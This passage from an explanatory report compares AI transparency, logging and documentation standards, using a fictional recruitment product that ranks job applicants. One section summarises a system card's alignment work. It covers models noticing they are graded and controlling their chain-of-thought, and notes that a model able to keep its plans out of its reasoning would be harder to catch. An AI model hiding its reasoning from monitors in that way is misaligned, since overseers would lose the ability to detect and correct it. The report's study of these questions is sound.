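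This list is called a System Transparency Assessment, and the example used to try it is RoboTED, a fictional teddy bear with cameras for eyes and a chatbot that runs in the cloud. RoboTED gets levels 1 and 2 for users, because parents receive a manual and there is an interactive guide online. It gets level 1 for the public, because it says it is a robot when it wakes, and level 2 for each of the other groups. The level for investigators is based on the assumption that the designers have added a log, because an earlier risk assessment found that the bear had none, which would have made an accident almost impossible to investigate.

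The same scales can guide the design of a product before it is built. In a System Transparency Specification, the designer chooses a level for each group and gives reasons, ideally using an ethical risk assessment. In Winfield and colleagues' second example, a fictional maker of vacuum-cleaning robots for hospitals specifies level 3 for investigators. It does not require the robot to log the reasons for its decisions (level 4), because the robot has few behaviours and does not learn.

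That argument is sensible for a vacuum cleaner. A language model can write almost anything and acquired its behaviour in training, so the same argument would lead the designer of the recruitment product towards level 4.

### Scoring the recruitment product

The recruitment product's scores depend on what it provides. Suppose that a notice on the employer's careers page tells applicants that software ranks applications and that the employer keeps their data for six months. An applicant who writes in gets the model's one-sentence reason for their score by email about a week later. Recruiters get a guide with sample applications, an online exercise, the reason next to each score, and a box for editing an application and running it again. The product keeps a time-stamped log of every prompt, score, reason and recruiter click, in the software company's own format.

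Although the applicant never touches the product, she counts as a user by analogy with a credit-scoring scenario in an annex to the standard. The scenario, which Schor and colleagues reproduce, treats loan applicants as the non-expert end users. The classification matters because the notice would probably reach level 2 if she were only a member of the public.

| Person | Group | Levels met | Evidence |
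|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant | Users | 0 | The notice has no scenarios or principles of operation, and a reason that takes a week is not "immediate" |
| Recruiter | Users | 1, 2 and 4, with 3 in doubt | Guide, exercise and edit box; the reason next to the score may not be true |
| Auditor | Accident investigators | 2 | Complete time-stamped log, but not in a standard format |

Most of this is easy to check. The employer could raise the applicant's result to level 1 by publishing a page that explains how the product ranks applications, with some examples. The log contains the scores, but its format keeps the auditor's result at level 2. The assessment also shows that the product is much more transparent to its buyers than to the people it ranks, a difference that a single grade would hide.

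A single score for users would be misleading here, because applicants and recruiters belong to the same group. A supplier that reported "users: levels 1, 2 and 4" would be describing only what recruiters see on their screen. A careful assessment has to give each kind of user a separate row.

### When the system has to know its own reasons

The recruiter's level 3 is in doubt because the test and the definition lead to different answers. The product displays a brief explanation immediately, so an assessor who checks for the function finds it. An assessor who applies the definition of transparency must also ask whether "Limited experience of leading a team" is truthful and relevant to the cause. In the earlier worked example, the career break lowered the applicant's score more than team experience did, so the explanation is technically true but misleading, which the definition warns against.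 Selective explanation, which ISO/IEC TS 6254 allows, is therefore much harder to defend under IEEE 7001.

Level 3 seems to have been written for robots whose control programs consist of explicit rules. Designers can have such a robot report the rule that fired, and the report will be true, but a language model has no such rule to report. Winfield and colleagues knew that the techniques needed to answer "why" and "what if" questions for non-experts were not ready to apply, and they expected particular trouble with deep neural networks.

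Level 4 is easier to satisfy honestly. Recruiters can delete an applicant's career break and run the application again, instead of asking the model what it would do without the break. In the earlier example, this raises her score from 40 to 58, while deleting her year as a team leader raises it only to 54. The result covers only the change they tried, but it shows what the product does, so nobody has to trust the model's account of itself. Recruiters should repeat each run if the scores vary. The scale may therefore have these two levels in the wrong order for language models.

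The function that level 5 requires has also become easier to build. When Schor and colleagues surveyed designers in late 2021, 26 of the 32 who rated level 5 thought it somewhat or extremely difficult to provide. Now it is easy to build a chat window that comments on each application as the recruiter scrolls, in whatever style the recruiter likes. Making the comments true is the difficult part, and an assessor who checks only that the function exists would not find out whether they are.

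The auditor would meet the same problem at level 4 of her own scale, where the log must record reasons. Winfield and colleagues point out that recording reasons requires access to the internal processes of a robot's control system, which its programming interface would not normally expose. The software company lacks that access to the language model because another firm built it. It can copy the model's sentence into the log as the "reason", but the explanation remains doubtful. The working group debated a version of this question. A raw log may need some explanation, but one generated by the system is an interpretation and can add errors.

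An auditor who inspects the product before it goes on sale is closer to a certifier and may want to know what the training data contained, which the software company probably can't tell her. IEEE 7001 rates whole systems, which suits the applicant's situation, but a supplier cannot reach the upper levels alone if the necessary information belongs to another supplier.

### Can assessors apply the levels?

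In late 2021, Schor and colleagues interviewed 22 people who design algorithmic systems, including engineers and product managers. Each saw one scenario from the standard and one of user levels 1 to 3. The standard recommends all three levels for those scenarios. Four people thought the level they saw was relevant, eleven thought it was relevant only under certain conditions, and seven thought it irrelevant. In the eleven interviews about credit scoring, everyone found the level incomplete, unrealistic or badly suited to the case. A product manager in finance objected that applicants would learn why they had been refused but not what to do next.

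A software engineer with thirty years' experience tried to apply the yes-or-no test to level 1 and gave up, because the definition does not specify who the users are or what they need to know. This is a serious objection to a standard whose main advantage is supposed to be testability. The applicant's level 0 was easy to decide only because the careers page had no scenarios. With one vague scenario, two assessors might well disagree. The same engineer also noted that a company with three or four reasons for refusing a loan, each of which might be true, could give the one likely to cause most offence.

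The sample was small and mostly French, and it came largely from the researchers' own networks. The interviews also measured opinions about the levels, so an experiment in which several assessors scored the same product would be better evidence on testability.

### Use on real systems

Published uses of IEEE 7001 are scarce. *Physiological data for affective computing in HRI with anthropomorphic service robots* describes a laboratory experiment that used the standard as a guide for designing one of its conditions. The researchers followed the specifications for users and for the public and bystanders by having a service robot give more and better information as it worked, with matching gestures, and by putting up signs around it.

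A limited search found no application of IEEE 7001 to a language model or a real chatbot. The nearest case is RoboTED, which is imaginary. Researchers do score language models for transparency, but they use other criteria. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, rated 39 models on 21 questions based on the documentation criteria in the EU's AI Act. Scores ranged from 18 to 38 out of 42, with an average of 26.9. The highest score went to Swiss AI's Apertus 70B, which was designed with the Act in mind. These scores measure what a developer discloses about a model, so the applicant would still be at level 0 if the software company switched to Apertus but the employer left its careers page unchanged.

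Winfield and colleagues hoped others would develop versions of the standard for particular fields, such as healthcare or driverless cars, and saw such versions as one sign of success. IEEE lists no active projects for the working group.

### IEEE 2894 and P2976

IEEE has a separate guide to explainable AI, IEEE 2894-2024, which it approved in February 2024. The guide describes an architectural framework for building, deploying and managing machine learning models with explanation methods. It defines explainable AI, sets out the types of explanation method and the situations each type suits, and covers how to evaluate the methods' performance. It overlaps with ISO/IEC TS 6254, and both documents are guidance. According to *On the relationship between Benchmarking, Standards and Certification in Robotics and AI* (2023), guidance does not require a specific course of action.

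P2976, a more ambitious IEEE project, would set mandatory and optional requirements that a system must meet before anyone may call it explainable, and would distinguish partially explainable systems from fully explainable ones. It would also define an XML schema, a fixed format that software can check, for describing those requirements. A purchaser could then compare two suppliers' statements field by field. Unless it names an audience, as the levels in IEEE 7001 do, "fully explainable" is an awkward label for a product that a recruiter can question but an applicant cannot. The most recent status found, in AI Standards Hub's entry *Standard for XAI* (last updated in July 2024), is pre-draft, the stage P2976 had reached in February 2021.

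## ETSI TS 104 224 and the logging standards: records of what a system did

The recruitment product reached only level 2 on the IEEE 7001 scale for investigators because the software company kept its log in its own format. Several bodies are working on more uniform records. ETSI's TS 104 224, which is free to read, sets requirements for documentation and logs. ISO/IEC and CEN are each writing a standard on logging alone, and software engineers have developed their own conventions.

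### Documentation for a layperson

ETSI published TS 104 224 in March 2025 as an extended version of a report from March 2023. Its first part concerns "static explicability", which is close to ordinary system documentation. This documentation is meant to give someone with no programming training a reasonable understanding of the main data flows and processing steps. It "shall" clearly identify the elements below. The last column shows what the software company might write.

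| Element | Status | Entry for the recruitment product |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose of the system and the role of AI in it | Mandatory | Ranks applications so that a recruiter can decide whom to interview; a language model assigns the scores |
| Where the data comes from, and how the provider verifies the source | Mandatory | Applicants' uploads, the employer's past job descriptions, and training data that another company collected |
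| What each data source is for | Mandatory | The CV gives evidence of experience; past job descriptions show what the employer usually wants |
| How the provider determines data quality | Strongly recommended | Monthly test of the text extractor on 50 scanned CVs |
| Who is liable for correcting errors in each element | Mandatory | The software company for the prompt and extractor, the model's developer for the model, the employer for the job description |

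The entry on liability may be the most useful to the applicant, since three organisations contributed to her score and each could blame the others. The documentation must also always describe the current system, which helps her. ETSI's example is a garden camera that recognises animals and later gains a component that analyses how they walk. In the recruitment product, the equivalent change would be a new prompt or a new model.

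The entry on data sources is much weaker. "Training data that another company collected" is true and completes the entry, but readers learn nothing from it. A layperson also has no easy way to check the product. The applicant sees one rank and has nothing to compare it with, whereas the camera's owner can walk a dog past the lens and see whether the system recognises it.

ETSI also gives the example of a recruitment system that filters candidates by a personal characteristic instead of merit. ETSI expects the required documentation to reveal that this filtering underlies the system's reasoning. The documentation might do so if the designer chose the characteristic on purpose or selected data to favour it. But nobody decided that the recruitment product should mark people down for career breaks. The model acquired that tendency in training, and the company could complete every row of the table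 accurately without knowing about it.

### The run-time service and its log

The second part of TS 104 224 describes a run-time service to "collect, maintain, make available and validate irrefutable evidence" about the purpose of an action and the data that contributed to it. ETSI compares this to non-repudiation, a security property that stops a party to a transaction from later denying that it took part. The service should establish that a particular component took part in an action or received another component's output. That would settle a dispute in which the employer blamed the model and the model's developer replied that the model had never received the application.

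ETSI TS 104 224 sets few requirements for the log. ETSI reasons that some AI systems make decisions so quickly that recording each one in detail could overload them. The documentation therefore "shall" identify which events the system logs, and each record "shall" contain enough to identify the conditions that triggered the event. ETSI only recommends recording the time, the software versions, the hardware, and the data with its supply chain. A record containing only "new application, model called" would arguably meet the requirement but would be of very little use to an investigator.

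A separate, stricter clause on data requires designers to assure the mathematical integrity of data in transit and in storage. ETSI suggests using cryptographic hashes for this. A hash is a short string that software computes from a file, and in practice any change to the file produces a different string. If the employer's website computes a hash when the applicant uploads her CV, and the recruitment product computes the same one on receipt, nobody altered the file on the way. ETSI only recommends assuring integrity for data in processing, which software is supposed to change.

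Parts of the document are unfinished. Annex A, which ETSI labels as normative, proposes a "trust value" for each trust relationship in a system, such as trust in a data source, and a vector sum of these values for the whole system. The metrics for determining the values are "for further study", so no company can calculate one yet. Methods for making a system transparent without making its model easier to steal are also under study. Annex A also lists questions beginning with what, why, when, how, where and who, but "why" means why an asset is in the system or why somebody is accessing it.

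### Precision, recall and written answers

TS 104 224 also requires the designer to define and publish the system's expected accuracy. ETSI recommends two measures:

$$\text{precision}=\frac{\text{true positives}}{\text{true positives}+\text{false positives}}\qquad \text{recall}=\frac{\text{true positives}}{\text{true positives}+\text{false negatives}}$$

In its worked example, a system looks for dogs in an image that contains twelve dogs and ten cats. It identifies eight animals as dogs, but three of them are cats. The system's precision is 5/8, or 62.5%, because five of its eight identifications are right. Its recall is 5/12, or about 42%, because it finds five of the twelve dogs. The seven cats that it correctly leaves out affect neither figure.

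These measures are somewhat hard to apply to the shortlist. Suppose 16 of the 120 applicants would do the job well and the product places eight of them in the top ten. Its precision is 8/10 and its recall is 8/16. But the employer interviews only those ten, so it can estimate precision but not recall, because it doesn't know how many good applicants the product missed. ETSI notes that both measures are reliable only against a known input.

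The precision of a written reason depends on how the assessor divides it into claims. A longer reason than the one the applicant received might read, "Has led a team for one year, has no safety certificate, has a forklift licence." If she does have the certificate and the other two claims are true, the precision is 2/3. An assessor who splits the first claim into "has led a team" and "did so for one year" gets 3/4 for the same sentence.

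Recall is harder to measure than precision because it requires a list of everything the reason should have contained. A list of true facts about the applicant has no natural end. To list the causes of her score instead, the assessor must already know them, and would then have little need for the explanation. Even perfect precision would not guarantee that the reason is faithful, because a claim can be true of the applicant without having affected her score.

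ETSI allows other measures of accuracy, as long as the documentation states which one the designer chose and what level the system should reach. The software company could publish a precision of 80% for its shortlists and leave out its written reasons.

### What the AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act classes recruitment systems as high-risk, so logging will be compulsory for the recruitment product once the Act's delayed rules for such systems apply. Article 12, which Spain's AI supervisory agency reproduces in a guide to record-keeping (AESIA, 2025), says a high-risk system must technically allow the automatic recording of events over its lifetime. These must include events relevant to identifying situations in which the system may present a risk or undergo a substantial modification, to the provider's monitoring after sale, and to the deployer's monitoring of the system in use. Article 12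 does not list explaining a decision to the person it affects as a purpose of logging.

Article 12 lists required log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition from a distance. Those logs must include the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. The Act doesn't specify fields for a system that ranks job applicants, for example. AESIA suggests some general ones, including a unique identifier, the user or system that logged the event, and the context in which the record arose.

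The provider and the deployer must each keep the logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose. The minimum is six months unless other law, in particular data protection law, provides otherwise.

### Two drafts that divide the work

Two standards in preparation are meant to fill in the detail, and *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) describes how they divide the work. ISO/IEC 24970 provides the technical foundation for logging in any kind of AI system. The European draft, prEN 18229-1, builds on it and maps the result to the AI Act, so that following the European standard can eventually give a presumption of conformity with the Act. This division follows a 1991 agreement between ISO and CEN to avoid duplicating standards.

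ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), the draft of 24970 that national bodies voted on from November 2025, groups the triggers for logging under operation, automated monitoring, and human oversight. Operation covers software errors, unusual inputs, possible attacks, and users' requests and their outcomes. Automated monitoring covers triggers such as unwanted bias and drift in the model's behaviour. A log entry can contain a timestamp, the source of the entry, a code for the type of event, the data, and an indication of severity.

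The fields required in every log seem best suited to recording breakdowns. According to VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), a summary from the German engineering association, they include error codes and messages, the failed operation, any retries and fallbacks, and whether the system notified the user. They also include timestamps, component identifiers and, where privacy permits, user IDs. But a language model can produce a fluent, badly mistaken sentence without any component reporting an error. Logging triggered by the outcome of a user's request could catch this, if the provider considers such outcomes relevant to risk.

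The ISO/IEC draft gives providers considerable discretion over which events to log, because it requires them to select events based on risk. They must explain and justify their criteria in the technical documentation, along with any limits due to storage or privacy and what the system does if the log's memory fills up, and an assessor can check all of this. The draft does not impose a common format, so conforming logs could differ. Its information model is only an example in an informative annex.

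CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), the draft of prEN 18229-1, defines an event as any change of states or circumstances, including an expected change that does not occur. Its examples include a device switching off and changes in a temperature reading, processor use or the accuracy of predictions, which suggests that the drafters had sensors and classifiers in mind. The provider has to consider events that point to hazardous situations or possible substantial modifications, and events that help the provider or deployer with monitoring. If the model's developer replaced the model in the recruitment product without announcing it, the replacement should at least be a candidate for the log.

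Under the same draft, the provider "shall" decide how much traceability the system needs by answering questions about the harm it could do. If the harm could be irreversible, the provider must keep logs until the harm can be identified and attributed. This retention rule might help the applicant more than any particular log field, because six months may be too short to notice that a product treats career breaks unfairly.

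Both standards appear to be unfinished in December 2026. Smith reported in June that ISO/IEC 24970 had reached its final draft and that prEN 18229-1 had reached its public enquiry, which opened on 28 May. The latest dated listing found is a Luxembourg government data sheet from July, Portail Qualité's *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026), which lists both as under development. DIN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) already uses the designation "ISO/IEC 24970:2026" but lists it as a project. The catalogue entry for prEN 18229-1, the CEN draft, gives 30 May 2027 as its publication date.

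It may be too late to change the first European edition much. According to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), CEN and CENELEC can skip the formal vote on AI standards after a positive enquiry, as an exceptional measure. Comments from the enquiry then go into the next version. For example, a reviewer who said in June that the draft should mention prompts might have to wait for the second edition.

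### What the log of an agent needs

The recruitment product calls its language model once for each application. An agent is a language model that works in a loop: it chooses an action, such as searching a database, receives the result, and then chooses the next action. A single request can lead to dozens of model calls. To reconstruct what happened, an investigator needs at least the following:

- The exact version of the model. A name such as "latest" is not enough, because the developer can put a different model behind it.
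- The system prompt, or standing instructions, in the wording that applied on that day.
- The retrieved documents, as the text that went into the prompt. A link is a poor substitute, since someone may edit the page.
- Every tool call, with its arguments, its result and its place in the sequence.
- The sampling settings, which control how the software picks each token.

The main sampling setting is the temperature, $T$. If the model gives token $i$ a raw score $z_i$, the software picks that token with probability

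$$P_i=\frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Suppose only two tokens could start the applicant's reason, "Limited" with a raw score of 2 and "Little" with a raw score of 1. At a temperature of 1, the software picks "Limited" 73% of the time. At 0.5 it does so 88% of the time, and at 2 only 62%. An investigator who reran the application at the wrong temperature would misjudge how stable the result was. Even with the right settings, a hosted model may not reproduce its output exactly, because small rounding differences can depend on how busy the server is. The log therefore has to include the output as well as the settings.

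OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that defines common formats for monitoring software, already has names for most of these fields in its conventions for generative AI. A trace follows one request from start to finish and consists of spans, one for each operation. Each span records when the operation began and ended and which other operation started it. In late 2025, the conventions used `gen_ai.request.model` for the model that the software requested and `gen_ai.response.model` for the model that responded. Other fields covered the temperature, the random seed, the number of tokens and the name of each tool.

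The conventions also had fields for the system prompt and for the model's input and output. Software was to omit these by default because the text can be long and sensitive. An auditor who received a default trace would know that a certain model ran for 1.4 seconds at a temperature of 0.7, but could not read its input or output. The conventions were still in development, so the field names could change. Even so, the conventions come closer than either draft standard to the industry-standard format that level 3 of IEEE 7001 calls for.

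### One application, traced

Suppose the software company adopts these conventions and switches on the recording of text. The trace for the applicant who came 41st might look like this, with the long texts shortened:

| Time | Operation | Record |
|---|---|---|
| 09:14:02.118 | Receive application | Application A-057; CV of three pages; hash matches the one from upload |
| 09:14:02.460 | Tool call: text extractor, version 3.2 | Input: three pages. Output: text of two pages. Status: success |
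| 09:14:02.902 | Retrieve past job descriptions | Two documents, with the full text that went into the prompt |
| 09:14:03.015 | Call model | Requested: "hr-model-latest". Answered: "hr-model-2026-10-14". System prompt: version 18, full text. Temperature 0.7; no seed; 3,000 input tokens, full text |
| 09:14:04.377 | Receive output | Score 40; "Limited experience of leading a team" |
| 09:31:40.006 | Sort 120 scores | A-057 in 41st place |
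| 10:05:47.230 | Recruiter R-03 opens the list | Viewed places 1 to 10; changed nothing |

In the second row, the extractor received three pages, returned two and reported success. If the third page describes the applicant's two years as a shift supervisor, the model never received that information. The matching hash shows that the file arrived intact, so the loss happened inside the product. The software company's documentation and ETSI's entry for the liable party together identify who has to correct the fault.

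Finding this required no theory of language models, but a log that recorded only errors, or the model's output without its input, would not have shown it. The last row also matters in a dispute, because it shows that no human looked at her application before the employer chose its interviewees.

### Storage and privacy

ISO/IEC warn that logging adds complexity and cost and can slow a system down. For the recruitment product, the storage cost is trivial. If each trace takes up 20 kilobytes, all 120 take up 2.4 megabytes.

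An agent can produce far more data. Suppose it makes 50 model calls, each call adds 2,000 tokens to the text, and the software sends the whole text to the model each time. A log that stores every input in full contains 2,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 50) = 2.55 million tokens, or about ten megabytes at four bytes per token. A log that stores only what each call added contains 100,000 tokens, or about 0.4 megabytes, and an investigator can rebuild the full inputs from it.

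Recording the model's internal computation would take much more storage. For a model with 80 layers and 8,192 numbers in each vector, at two bytes per number, one vector per layer takes up about 1.3 megabytes for every token. The applicant's 3,000 input tokens would need 3.9 gigabytes, and the inputs of all 120 applicants would need about 470 gigabytes. Anyone who has the exact text and the same version of the model can compute these vectors again, apart from small rounding differences. Keeping the text and one copy of the model takes much less storage than keeping the vectors for every applicant.

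Privacy is the harder constraint. The log contains whole CVs, and a career break may reveal an illness or the birth of a child. Even without names, a list of past employers and dates can identify a person. Removing the career break would protect the applicant's privacy but destroy the evidence she needs. Keeping only a hash of the text does not solve this, because a hash can confirm that a document is the right one but cannot restore a lost one.

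Controlling access seems more promising than deleting fields. According to VDE's summary of the ISO/IEC draft, outsiders may see logs only if they have permission and can guarantee secure storage and later deletion. The software company could encrypt the full text and store it separately, give its engineers only times, versions and error codes, and open the text when an applicant complains or a regulator asks.

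### What a perfect log leaves open

The European draft gives logs a fairly modest purpose. For Article 12, CEN defines traceability as the ability to reconstruct from the logs a sufficient account of how the system was functioning. An account is sufficient if it lets an authority or the provider verify that the system matched the version on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. The applicant's trace would provide much of the evidence needed for this. But it would not show whether her short spell as a team leader or her career break had lowered her score, since both were in the text that the model received.

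ETSI is more ambitious in its stated goal, which is to ensure "that the rationale for a decision is clear" rather than to record every decision in detail. But none of the fields it recommends would supply a rationale in the ISO/IEC sense. Adding the probability of each token would show that "Limited" was more likely than "Little", but not why either was likely. The company could also log any chain of thought, the intermediate text that some models write before they answer, but this is more output from the same model, and logging it would not establish whether it is good evidence of the rationale.

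The auditor can use the log to run an experiment. She can take the recorded input, restore the missing page, and run the model 50 times on each version at the recorded temperature. If the average score rises from 40 to 52, and single scores have a standard deviation of four points, the standard error of the difference is 0.8 points. She could be confident that the missing page lowered the applicant's score by about twelve points. She could test the effect of the career break the same way. Both tests depend on the developer still offering the model version named in the trace.

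## Model cards, system cards and the draft US documentation standard

The trace from the recruitment product identifies the model that scored the applicant as "hr-model-2026-10-14" but contains nothing about the model's training, tests or limitations. Such information usually goes in a model card or a system card. Developers largely decide for themselves what to include, so readers have trouble comparing these documents. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is now drafting a common template.

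### From two pages to two hundred

In *Datasheets for Datasets* (2018), Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed that every dataset should come with a datasheet, as electronic components do. It would record why the dataset's creators collected the data, what it contains, how they cleaned it and which uses they advise against. Margaret Mitchell and colleagues extended the idea to models in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019). Their model card is a one- to two-page record of a model's intended use, data and performance, with separate results for different groups of people. One example card, for a classifier that detects smiles in photographs, showed whether the classifier made more mistakes with older men than with young women, but did not explain why it had misread a particular face.

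Developers of language models expanded the format into system cards, which also cover the safeguards around a model and tests of the model and safeguards together. OpenAI published one for GPT-4 in March 2023, and Anthropic, which develops Claude, publishes them for its new models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the models it released in September is more than 200 pages long, according to *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a review of that release. The review describes system cards as covering a new model's main properties in safety, alignment (whether it behaves as its developer intends) and model welfare (whether it has interests of its own that matter).

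### A system card from November 2026

Anthropic's next card covers Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which are one model in two products. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology and is available to everyone, while organisations have to apply for access to Mythos. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) goes through the card section by section.

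Its alignment chapter covers the model's reasoning and internals. Section 6.6.1 covers white-box work, in which researchers examine a model's internal computations as well as its outputs. Section 6.6.2.2 is about "verbalized grader awareness", when the model writes in its reasoning that somebody is grading it. Section 6.6.4.9 is about chain-of-thought controllability, or how far the model can control what it writes in its reasoning text. Developers read that text to catch misbehaviour, and a model that could keep its plans out of it would be harder to catch.

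These sections help Anthropic and its critics judge whether the model is safe to release. They are closer to interpretability research than anything in a 2019 model card, but they cover the model's general behaviour, not single outputs.

The card can still help a software company choose a model. Anthropic gave 32 people difficult research tasks involving either bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) or rare earths, and 27 said they could not have completed the task within 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the submissions without it would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for an earlier model, Opus 5.5. But Anthropic also reports "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment". The model cited literature that was only superficially relevant and overrated the novelty of small variations on existing work. A recruitment company might therefore test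 whether the model also overrates ordinary careers that applicants describe in impressive terms.

Mowshowitz accepts most of Anthropic's conclusions but objects that the scores rise from card to card without Anthropic specifying which score would trigger the next safety threshold. He also disputes Anthropic's decision that the model had not crossed a threshold for autonomy. His evidence includes an estimate by METR, an independent evaluator, that AI is speeding up AI research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9. He can dispute such decisions because Anthropic publishes much of the evidence for them. Comparing the card with those of other developers is difficult because they choose different headings and tests.

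### Scoring what developers disclose

For *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) ask every developer the same 100 questions. A foundation model is one that other products, such as the recruitment product, build on. Each question, or indicator, comes with notes on what would satisfy it and an example of a sufficient answer.

| Domain | Indicators | Examples |
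|---|---|---|
| Upstream | 34 | Sources of training data, computing power, energy use |
| Model | 30 | Size and architecture, tests of capabilities and risks, log of changes |
| Downstream | 36 | Amount of use, default system prompt, reports of misuse |

The team contacted 23 companies and scored 13. Seven of the 13 prepared their own reports. For the other six, including Anthropic and DeepSeek, the team collected public information, partly with an AI agent whose findings they checked by hand.

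IBM scored 95 out of 100, the highest result in the index's three editions. IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs form the leading group, with an average of 78. Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI, DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba average 36, and Mistral, Midjourney and xAI average 15. According to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*, xAI and Midjourney share no information about their training data, their models' risks or how they reduce those risks.

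The average score across all companies was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and about 41 in 2025. Wan and colleagues conclude that the earlier progress has deteriorated, but the fall has several causes. The four companies new to the index scored 32, 26, 14 and 14, and the 2025 average would be about 49 without them. Five of the fourteen companies from 2024 are no longer in the index. The team also rewrote the indicators and, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), made several stricter.

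Still, some of the decline is real. AI21 Labs disclosed its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025. The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit reports also fell, from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025. Much of the rise in 2024 came from that year's reports, in which companies published new information on an average of 16.6 indicators.

The indicator closest to explanation is "Intermediate tokens", which covers whether end users can see the model's chain of thought. A developer can satisfy it even if the chain of thought is unfaithful. The indicator on system prompts is also useful, because a system prompt shapes every output, but it covers the developer's default prompt for at least one distribution channel, not the recruitment company's prompt.

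Many developers don't disclose even basic information about their models. According to Stanford CRFM, Amazon, Google, Midjourney, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI scored zero on the four indicators for this information, which includes model size and architecture. A company that builds on one of their models may be unable to give an auditor these details.

Other reviewers have focused on what happens after release. AIhub's *Report on foundation model impacts released* (2026) describes a study for the non-profit Partnership on AI in which Jacob Pratt and Albert Tanjaya reviewed more than 150 papers, articles, websites and reports. They assessed how well 13 providers document the effects of their models, including whether they share information about use and report incidents. Harm to an applicant from a biased ranking is one effect a provider could document, if someone noticed and reported it.

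### The template in NIST AI 300-1

Unlike an index, which can embarrass a company that discloses little, NIST's draft standard, NIST AI 300-1, gives the company a document to fill in. The draft grew out of the "Zero Drafts" project, in which NIST writes a thorough first draft of a standard and then hands it to a standards body. NIST set out its plan in the *Extended Outline* (2025) and published the initial public draft in July 2026.

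Amironesei and Dunietz divide their draft into advice and templates. The advice covers how an organisation should produce documentation, for instance by writing it throughout development instead of at the end. The templates, one for datasets and one for models, contain nearly all the requirements. The model template has eight main headings, called "root fields". A default profile, which is a more detailed version of the template, raises the status of most of these fields.

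| Root field | Base template | Default profile | Possible entry for the model behind the recruitment product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying descriptors | Required | Required | "hr-model-2026-10-14", a language model for text |
| Intended use | Optional | Recommended | Summarising and classifying documents; nobody has tested it on hiring decisions |
| Usage rights and restrictions | Optional | Required if outsiders can use the model under specific terms, otherwise recommended | Commercial licence |
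| Design | Optional | Recommended | Transformer; text in, text out |
| Training | Optional | Recommended | Public web pages and licensed books |
| Evaluation | Optional | Recommended | Scores on three reading tests |
| Maintenance and monitoring | Optional | Recommended | Monthly tests; customers hear of changes by email |
| Governance | Recommended | Recommended | Internal review before release |

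The one required field "shall" contain enough information to determine whether a given model is the one the document describes. Suppose the developer publishes a document for "hr-model-latest" and later uses that name for a different model. An auditor with the applicant's trace could no longer tell whether the document describes the model that scored her, so the document would not meet the requirement.

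A document must follow three rules to conform to the base template. The content of each field it includes must match the field's description, with nothing irrelevant added. If the document contains information that belongs in a particular field, it must include that field and put the information, or a reference to it, there. Every required field must have content. The second rule helps readers most, because it prevents a developer from scattering test results across a long document without an entry under "Evaluation".

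A field can also refer to an external document. A developer with a 200-page system card could write a short document with eight headings, each pointing to the relevant pages. This would take little work and make cards from different companies much easier to compare.

However, there is no explicit requirement that the content be true. Amironesei and Dunietz recommend, using the word "should", that documents be factual, technically precise and evidence-based. An assessor who checked only the requirements could arguably pass a document with a false benchmark score. IEEE 7001, by contrast, includes truthfulness in its definition of transparency. The default profile recommends a field describing how the organisation checked its documentation, but a developer can leave it out and still conform.

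The default profile also sets a low minimum in other respects. Its subfields require a brief description of the model and, if two cells in the draft are swapped, as they appear to be, a version number for the document. They also require licence terms when outsiders use the model under specific conditions. Further requirements depend on circumstances, such as a planned date for withdrawing the model. If none of these applies, a developer could conform with little more than a name, a version, a short description and a licence.

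### How a profile could ask for more

Anyone may write a profile that adapts the templates to an industry, a type of model, a level of risk or a country's policy requirements. A profile can add fields, attach conditions to them and turn an optional root field into a recommended or required one, but it cannot weaken the base template. Anyone claiming conformity must say whether the document conforms to the base template or to a particular profile.

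An association of employers could write a profile for hiring, for example. It might add a subfield "Evidence on stated reasons" under "Evaluation" and make it required whenever the developer offers the model for decisions about people. The entry would have to describe how the developer tested whether the model's reasons were faithful, on how many cases and with what result. Under the draft's rules, "Evaluation" would then become required in the same circumstances, because a subfield cannot be required where its parent is optional. (A profile may instead make a subfield required only if its parent has content.)

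This is probably the best feature of the draft, because a committee that cannot agree on a universal requirement for explanations can still produce a template for narrower groups to build on. But the employers could not make a developer use their profile, and a developer whose model serves thousands of purposes has little reason to document hiring in particular. A large purchaser could demand conformity in its contract. A certification scheme could go further. Amironesei and Dunietz note that such a scheme can turn recommendations into requirements.

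### One optional field on explainability

The default profile for models already has an optional subfield, 4.3, called "Explainability and Interpretability". It covers "any efforts" to ensure that the model produces its outputs in a way that humans can understand, interpret and reason about counterfactually. Counterfactual reasoning here would mean working out what score the applicant would have received without her career break.

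A developer could complete this field with the sentence "We train the model to give reasons for its answers." That answers the field, because it describes an effort, but it does not show that the reasons are faithful. The field is also under "Design" rather than "Evaluation", the heading for evidence of the model's quality and fitness for use. None of the subfields under "Evaluation" mentions explanations or interpretability. A developer that had tested its model's explanations could report the results there with its other metrics, but nothing in the profile would prompt it to do so.

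No field asks for explanations of individual outputs either. This is less of a fault, because the developer publishes the document before the applicant applies, so it cannot explain her score. Leaving out evidence about the model's explanations in general is harder to defend. If the software company knew that a model's stated reasons had matched the causes of its decisions in, say, 60% of test cases, it might hesitate to email those reasons to applicants.

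NIST itself once started from the explanation. In *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021), also known as NIST IR 8312, Jonathon Phillips and colleagues proposed that an explainable system should satisfy these principles:

- **Explanation:** the system gives evidence or reasons for its outputs or processes.
- **Meaningful:** the intended audience can understand them.
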